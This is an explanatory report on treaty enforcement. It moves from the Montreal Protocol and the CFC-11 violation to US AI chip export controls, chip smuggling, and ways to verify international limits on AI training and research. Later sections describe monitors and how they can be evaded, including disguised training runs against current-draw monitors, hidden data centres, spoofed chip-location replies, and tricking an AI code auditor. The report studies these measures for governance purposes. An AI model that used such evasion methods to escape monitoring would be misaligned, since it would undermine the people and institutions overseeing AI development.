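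## Can money, market access and supply controls do what inspectors cannot?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out the main chemicals harming the ozone layer, has no inspectors. Its members report their own production and trade to a small secretariat. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and they have eliminated nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. The treaty's designers paid more attention to making membership worthwhile than to catching cheats.

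### Why countries might keep a treaty that nobody enforces

The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty. Countries can refuse to join, and members can leave, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country joins and complies because it is better off doing so. Free-riding makes this difficult, because a country that stays outside still benefits from what the members do.

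Suppose ten countries share the ozone layer. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of 2.5, and each cut brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country would cut alone, because it would pay 2.5 to gain 1. If all ten cut, each would be better off by 7.5. But a country that then left the agreement would save 2.5 and lose only 1, so the agreement would collapse.

A stable agreement has only three members, each better off by 0.5. If one left, the other two would each gain 2 from their cuts at a cost of 2.5, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its 0.5. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it already receives a benefit of 3 without making a cut. In general, if a cut costs *c* and brings each country *b*, the number of members in a stable agreement is the smallest whole number that is at least *c*/*b*.

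Barrett also tried a repeated game in which countries cannot rely on a punishment they would later prefer to cancel. In both models, such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

Trade can change this result. Suppose trade between any two of the ten countries is worth 0.4 to each, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. Joining now costs a country 1.5 (the 2.5 it pays for its cut, minus its own benefit of 1), but it gains trade with members and loses trade with outsiders. If *m* of the nine other countries are members, it joins if

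0.4 × [*m* − (9 − *m*)] > 1.5

If six other countries have joined, the gain in trade is 1.2 and the country stays out, but if seven have joined, the gain is 2.0 and it joins too. If every country expects at least seven others to join, all ten do and none wants to leave, but if they expect fewer, the agreement never starts.

The threat to stop trading also has to be believable, and it may not be, because stopping trade hurts the members too. Each member loses 0.4 in trade for every outsider excluded. Three members facing seven outsiders would each lose 2.8 to protect an agreement worth 0.5 to them, so they would probably keep trading. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

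### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The protocol first dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The negotiators wanted to avoid a treaty with too few members, so they agreed that it would take effect only after ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals.

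Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later, they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They could exempt a non-member that showed it was meeting the limits. As more countries joined, the market left for outsiders shrank until they had little choice but to follow, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The treaty also assured chemical companies of a growing market for CFC substitutes.

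Rich countries needed little persuasion. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2075, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency estimated benefits of $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. In Barrett's terms, *b* was larger than *c* for the biggest producer, so free-riding was a much smaller problem than in the example.

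Poorer countries had less reason to join. India planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first refused. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Seven developing and seven developed countries govern the fund, which has approved more than $4 billion. Developing countries also got about ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

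A country that cannot meet its obligations may report itself to a ten-member committee, which looks first for a practical solution. The treaty's members can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The treaty's members restricted its CFC exports and supported international funding for the phase-out, and Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000. The procedure combined the managerial and enforcement approaches to compliance.

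The members can also tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without negotiating a new one. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can decide, and the change binds everyone. Countries need to ratify a change only if it adds new chemicals. The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their CFC use by 1999, but by 1992 the members had agreed to end it there by 1996.

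Researchers disagree about whether the treaty caused these cuts. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the early reductions were about what countries would have made voluntarily. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions under the treaty with those expected without cooperation and concluded that it had a real effect. The effect was probably largest in developing countries, which had been planning to use more CFCs and which received the money.

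### The return of CFC-11

Manufacturers used one of these gases, CFC-11, mainly to make insulating foam. The treaty banned its production worldwide from 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly as the foam aged.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the decline in the concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The team estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the source was in East Asia, because CFC-11 levels at the site had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial pollutants.

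Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11. They preferred it because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes and made good foam.

Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from China. Researchers used weather models to work out where the air had come from and how much gas would have produced each spike. In 2019 they reported in *Nature* that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

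Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has firmly located the rest. The two stations receive little air from western China, and large parts of the world had no suitable stations.

China's government said its own inspections had found only small amounts of CFC-11, but it closed illegal production sites, prosecuted offenders and set up new testing laboratories. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined an insulation company that had bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11 and sent the company's head to prison. The other members of the treaty asked for information and better national enforcement but did not impose penalties.

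Global CFC-11 emissions soon fell, from an average of 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, Science News reported. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) found that annual emissions from the region had dropped by about 10,000 tonnes, to roughly their level before 2013.

In Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, Montzka said of the 2018 study, "We raised a red flag." Exposure very probably helped lower CFC-11 emissions, but it may not be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues found that emissions of two gases associated with making CFC-11 began to fall one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the 2018 study appeared, perhaps because China was already closing polluting factories for other reasons.

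The monitoring also detected only the gas that escaped. Park and colleagues estimated that foam and other products in eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than they would have without new production. That is many times the yearly increase in emissions, and much of it will leak out over the coming decades.

The violation lasted about five years before anyone reported it. That delay was tolerable because ozone recovers over decades, so a response years late could still prevent most of the damage. The same delay would have been far too long for a violation involving Iran's enriched uranium.

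Several things made the violation easier to deal with than most. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years and spreads around the world, so scientists could measure it without entering China. Substitutes cost only modestly more. A few chemical companies had once made most of the world's CFCs, and several of them profited from the replacements. The Chinese government also had no evident stake in the illegal factories. It had accepted $150 million from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC plants, and the illegal producers were breaking Chinese law, so the scientists were in effect helping it police its own companies.

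### American controls on AI chips

The United States has tried to limit China's AI industry by denying it the most advanced chips. These controls are not part of an agreement, and China opposes them. They began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department tightened the rules a year later.

The policy has changed often since then. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended controls to most of the world, but in May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July,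 and China then limited imports of the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had normally refused licences for such chips but would now judge each application separately. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold in the United States. An American laboratory had to test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The chips also had to pass through the United States, which collected a 25 per cent tariff.

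*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. The rule's conditions would have been hard to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) pointed out that buyers can redirect chips after import, that shell companies can hide the real owner, and that commercial and military work overlap in China.

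China was the main obstacle to these sales. It restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and the first deliveries arrived only in August. By November about 600,000 of the chips were stuck in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

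The day before, the United States had restricted Chinese companies' renting of American chips in foreign data centres, which the rules had generally allowed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that under the new rule, data centres abroad must identify their users if they serve companies from China and certain other countries. Sellers also need new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of smuggling. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

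### How many chips got through?

Researchers have to infer how many chips are smuggled from the cases that come to light. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, adds up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations. By the end of 2025, these chips had the combined computing capacity of about 282,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of this total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

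Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving the legal market and adjusts for undiscovered cases. Epoch AI thinks about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, but that the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. If the known cases had brought 150,000 H100-equivalents to China, the total would be 600,000 at a 25 per cent detection rate, 1.5 million at 10 per cent, and fewer than 190,000 at 80 per cent.

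The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the amount each sells. It builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were patchy. The table compares Epoch AI's combined result with two earlier estimates, one by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

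| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent, since the two later ones both draw on CNAS. Trade statistics are a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

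Smuggling pays well enough to be hard to deter. Smuggled servers sell in China for roughly 1.5 to 2 times their original price. If a smuggler who is caught loses only the goods, deterrence under the condition *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*) requires a detection probability of 33 to 50 per cent, which is higher than Epoch AI's middle estimate of 25 per cent. Investigators also tend to discover smuggling after the chips have arrived and the smuggler has been paid. Prison sentences strengthen the deterrent, but only for people whom American courts or their partners can reach.

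### Checking where a chip is

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US officials hid tracking devices in AI chip shipments they considered risky. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check the location of every advanced chip exported.

The main proposal for checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. If the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, so a chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in mainland China.

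A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. A chip that does not reply may be in China, broken or switched off. An official would have to investigate, so the method works best as a guide for inspectors. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also make another device answer in its place.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a system to verify chip locations would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and argues that supporters have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It still expects the checks to produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive. It recommends that a trusted third party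 run the system and that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has objected to "kill switches" and "backdoors" in its chips, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip.

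The bill would also let the government choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company can move chips before the auditors arrive if it knows when they are coming. Random inspection dates are meant to remove this weakness.

A critic in Tech Policy Press raises the more basic problem that a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore may be running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The November rule on foreign data centres addresses this gap, but it relies on the data centres to identify their customers correctly.

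Congress may soon decide whether to add several chip bills to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for doing so on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Have the controls slowed China down?

The controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China. Epoch AI's middle estimates imply that at the end of 2025 China had computing power equal to about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, a third of it from smuggled chips, out of roughly 22 million worldwide. The world's second-largest economy therefore had only about 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power, not counting what Chinese companies rented abroad. IFP estimated that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power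 produced in 2026 as China.

Partial export controls may have helped smugglers. China spent almost $18 billion on the legal H20, for about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or some $80,000 per H100-equivalent. The black-market chips that the Financial Times traced in mid-2025 cost about $1 billion for 44,000 H100-equivalents, or $23,000 each. This measure understates how well the H20 runs finished models, but for training new models, a company could get far more for its money on the black market.

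Opponents of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chips and deprive American companies of a large market. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that giving up that market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August Chinese chips were taking over the market Nvidia had hoped to regain.

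Supporters reply that China would have built its own industry anyway. It set up a national fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the controls. IFP expects China to favour domestic chips through purchasing rules whatever the United States does, and expects production by the Chinese company Huawei to fall well short of demand. American chip sales would then add to China's computing power without replacing Chinese chips. Huawei's own supply seems to have been inadequate, since it allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

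China's response to the H200 is a partial test of whether the controls were the main reason for its drive towards self-sufficiency. If they were, relaxing them should have weakened that drive. Instead, China left about as many H100-equivalents in Hong Kong as smugglers had probably delivered in all the previous years. This supports the view that China wanted its own industry regardless of the controls. But the United States had reversed its chip policy several times within a year, so China also had good reason to expect another reversal. The controls may have started a drive towards self-sufficiency that lifting them could not undo.

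The controls have therefore probably delayed China but also given its chip makers a more secure home market. How long the delay lasts depends on how quickly those companies can increase production.

### Imposed controls and agreed incentives

Supply controls have a great advantage over a treaty because they do not need the other side's consent. The United States could start imposing them in 2022 without negotiating with China or opening its own data centres to inspectors.

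Supply controls need the consent of other suppliers. TSMC makes over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and Dutch and Japanese companies make essential manufacturing equipment. One of the bills before Congress would press those countries to match American restrictions. Coordination can be difficult. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an older export-control group, decides by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the group's lists, according to Wasil and colleagues.

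The controls are also easier to evade because China has not agreed to them. Selling smuggled chips is legal there, so the police have no reason to pursue the dealers, and the United States has to catch the chips on their way through other countries. By contrast, when foreign scientists found illegal CFC-11, they could give the evidence to a government that had promised to stop it. Chips also lack two features that helped the ozone treaty, because nobody can measure them from abroad and the substitutes are worse.

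Access to technology can instead be part of a bargain. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy and the OPCW helps its members use chemistry for peaceful purposes, which gives countries a reason to join. The United States could in principle offer chips in return for Chinese limits on dangerous AI work. The January 2026 rule required assurances from the exporter and the buyer, but it did not require the Chinese government to accept such limits.

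The unused H200s suggest that such an offer would have to be more reliable than American policy has been. The Multilateral Fund paid for new equipment that a country could keep, whereas a country that depends on imported chips needs new ones every few years. The United States could therefore stop deliveries if China broke its promises, but for the same reason China might prefer not to depend on them.

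## Which limits on AI could be checked, and where do the checks fail?

The supply chain that lets the United States restrict chip exports could also help countries verify an agreement on AI. Developing AI takes computing power, data and algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends building verification around the chips that supply computing power, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy and hard to count.

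Making AI chips also depends on very few companies. Besides TSMC, these include the Dutch company ASML, which makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the three companies that make the fast memory the chips need. Large clusters also use a lot of power. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts day and night, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes.

Many proposals therefore set a compute threshold, usually a limit on the total number of operations used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify such a limit. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and the other two set it at 10²⁷, a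 thousand times MIRI's limit.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run cluster might use 40 per cent of its chips' capacity for training. The table shows roughly how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit at that rate.

| Limit (operations) | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
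| 10²⁵ | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 800 years | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the strictest limit in a month but would take a human lifetime to break the loosest. Whether other countries can verify a limit therefore depends heavily on how small a cluster they can find.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands, say countries have three tasks: keep monitored chips within the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

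### Tracking new chips

Tracking new chips looks manageable, at least technically. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow every AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse permission to send chips or chip-making equipment anywhere else, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production. If tracking failed, governments could halt all production, because only a handful of plants matter. Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for the most advanced chips are too large and complex for any country to build secretly now.

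Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which may be more serious. Inspectors would need access to plants in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and to the plants that China is expanding. Smugglers have also moved hundreds of thousands of chips past current export controls, though an agreement could at least oblige China to help stop the smuggling.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods that an AI agreement might use later. Officials could inspect data centres by video, check whether a buyer's declared use of its chips fits its line of business, and audit how much capacity cloud companies assign to each customer. The first two methods are relatively established, but the cloud audits would be new.

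### Finding hidden data centres

Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. By Epoch AI's count, the world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and researchers could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Of the others, it attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still allow a hidden cluster of up to about a million chips, and a million H100s could reach even the 10²⁷ limit in about a month.

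Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large data centres, and the ones it has found hold about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. It looked only for large and visible sites, so a wider search would find more.

In satellite images, analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large water-cooled machinery, which is unusual for a building that may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, nothing visible from outside distinguishes the site.

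The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to determine the detection threshold precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this one analysis. More effort might reveal smaller sites.

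Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these. Seismologists looking for small nuclear tests have a similar problem. Even when analysts find a data centre, satellite images probably won't show whether it is used for AI (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

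These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is hiding one, other countries cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of this range would be difficult. A cluster of 10,000 could break the 10²⁵ limit in a month, while one of 100,000 would need most of a year to break the 10²⁷ limit. A higher limit therefore gives other countries much more time to discover a violation. The range is uncertain because Koopmanschap and Barten did not study concealment in depth and intelligence agencies may have secret detection methods.

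Workers may reveal data centres that satellites miss. A large one needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But a small site has fewer employees who might come forward, and even a large workforce can stay quiet for years. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people, yet no senior insider defected until seventeen years after the ban on such weapons.

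### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared site know where the chips are but not what they are computing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, examines how to turn a broad goal into a claim that somebody can check. For example, "AI development is safe" is too broad to check, but "no training run used more than 10²⁵ operations" is specific enough. The paper discusses methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that some are much more mature than others.

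Human inspection is among the most mature ways to check limits on AI. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's survey says countries could almost immediately send people to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. But nobody can tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Electrical measurements may help verify what AI chips are being used for. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip most often used for AI, for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training models or running them. A statistical model trained on permitted work flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded intervals that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also detected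 all 188 episodes of prohibited training that alternated with permitted work, usually within a few seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a 10,000-chip cluster did the same, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. A single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate well, and inspectors could combine readings from many chips, but that approach would need testing on a large cluster. The method also relies on a recording of permitted work. If the recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss prohibited training, so inspectors would have to supervise how the recording is made.

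Inspectors could also check the data that enter and leave a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device on every cable to the outside world. The operator would keep the data, and the device would give inspectors only a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Inspectors could later choose hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data without revealing them. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing this (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96), however many records there were.

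The designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of a data centre, but would not directly prevent the work. Someone would also have to watch the building to make sure it had no other connections.

To test whether a declaration is true, inspectors could rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. AI chips do not always produce the same result twice, so the two sides would have to agree on how much difference to accept. They would also need the trusted computers. Harack and colleagues propose that countries create a data centre that each has verified, where they could run such checks without seeing each other's secrets.

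Chips could record their own activity. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, these records could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips do, and some of the necessary security features are already common. But each side would have to trust that no supplier had tampered with the chips, and companies might have to replace any that weren't secure enough. MIRI notes that current chips were not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker.

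Cryptographic proofs would replace some of this trust with mathematics. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published FlashProve, a system that proves which model produced a given response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the computing overhead at 70 to 95 times, but if inspectors asked for proofs of only one response in a thousand, the extra computing would come to 7 to 9.5 per cent. The proofs cover running a model but not training it.

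*Verifying International Agreements on AI* drew on 18 expert interviews and proposed six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into chips
- devices that monitor network traffic
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

It outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem it identified, but warned that countries could probably get around the first three layers until researchers had made substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The field is still small. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss the main technical methods.

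Until verification tools are ready, countries could switch data centres off instead. Koopmanschap and Barten call the task of keeping monitored chips within the rules solvable because an operator can cut the power to a whole site and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, similarly concludes that a pause in training would probably mean shutting data centres down with today's tools, and that better tools would let them reopen for permitted work. Better monitoring would therefore lower the cost of an agreement and make it more reliable.

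### Counting how much compute goes to research

Some proposals would slow AI development without closing data centres, by limiting the share of compute that companies use for it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, recommends that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on AI research would need such audits, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was monitoring.

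In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give the example of a company that would reduce the share of its compute used to make its models more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. They consider basic reporting too easy to manipulate to verify a slowdown, but think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size would hardly matter for a cut this large, but it could hide a violation of a much tighter limit.

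The auditors would also have to decide which work counts as making models more capable. A company might use one experiment to make a model both safer and more useful. As with biological research, the classification would depend partly on the work's purpose, which power meters and activity logs do not record.

### When a model improves after training

A limit on training covers only part of what makes an AI system capable. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to reason, and many copies can work on a problem together. Developers can also improve a model with comparatively little further training. MIRI's draft treaty limits this further training to 10²³ operations, a tenth of its limit for a full training run.

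Verification would be simpler if chips were allowed only to run approved models. Inspectors would then only need to recognise permitted work, as Kimpson's monitor does. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in this approach but warns against relying on it alone. The main alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is technically harder but would let some training continue.

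Reinforcement learning, a common training method, makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use. During much of the process, the model generates answers just as it does in ordinary use, and the developer then adjusts the model according to how good the answers are. A sensor that distinguishes training from use by power consumption may therefore detect reinforcement learning less reliably than other training.

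Even perfect proof that a chip runs only approved models would not show what people use them for. If an approved model can do AI research, running it may be enough to break the agreement. Scher considers requiring software that scans users' requests and models' responses for forbidden research. AI companies already scan for other kinds of misuse, so adding this one would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scanning covered everything would be much harder, and some users might fool the software. Because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, inspectors would also have to monitor nearly every relevant cluster.

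### Could countries verify a ban on research?

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict some research as well as compute, because better methods let developers achieve more with the same chips. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 ways countries might verify such restrictions or support compliance with them. Eight concern secret projects, twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of declared chips, and three would keep dangerous models or methods from spreading.

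Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to create about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Even MIRI's draft, the strictest of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100s.

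But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at large scale. Researchers working in secret would therefore want a big cluster to find out which ideas work. Scher suggests that inspectors review training runs on monitored clusters for methods that nobody has used openly before. These reviews could not detect the original experiments, but they could keep the results from being used on the largest known clusters.

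Inspectors could also watch the researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Governments could question them, ask them to register their plans in advance and station auditors at their companies. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. To protect trade secrets, an AI system could read the companies' code and report only possible violations, but inspectors would need to be sure that it saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

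A legal ban might greatly reduce the banned research even before inspections began, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses that effort on this research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate probably applies better to companies and universities than to a secret government project, whose staff would have the government's protection.

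Monitoring human researchers works less well once AI systems can do the research. A secret project would need chips but few or no human experts, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers. AI systems are also easier to copy and harder to find than people, but governments could monitor them closely without invading anyone's privacy. Scher considers unknown data centres the most difficult part of the problem, because a project could use them to run both experiments and the AI systems doing the research.

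Monitoring people would have serious drawbacks. The methods Scher lists include software that records what researchers do on their work computers, lie detectors and undercover operations. A government could misuse these to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate science. Scher deliberately does not say which research countries should forbid, but inspectors could not enforce a ban without a clear answer. Inspectors may be no better at judging the purpose of a piece of code than the purpose of a fermenter.

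### Testing models and tracking copies

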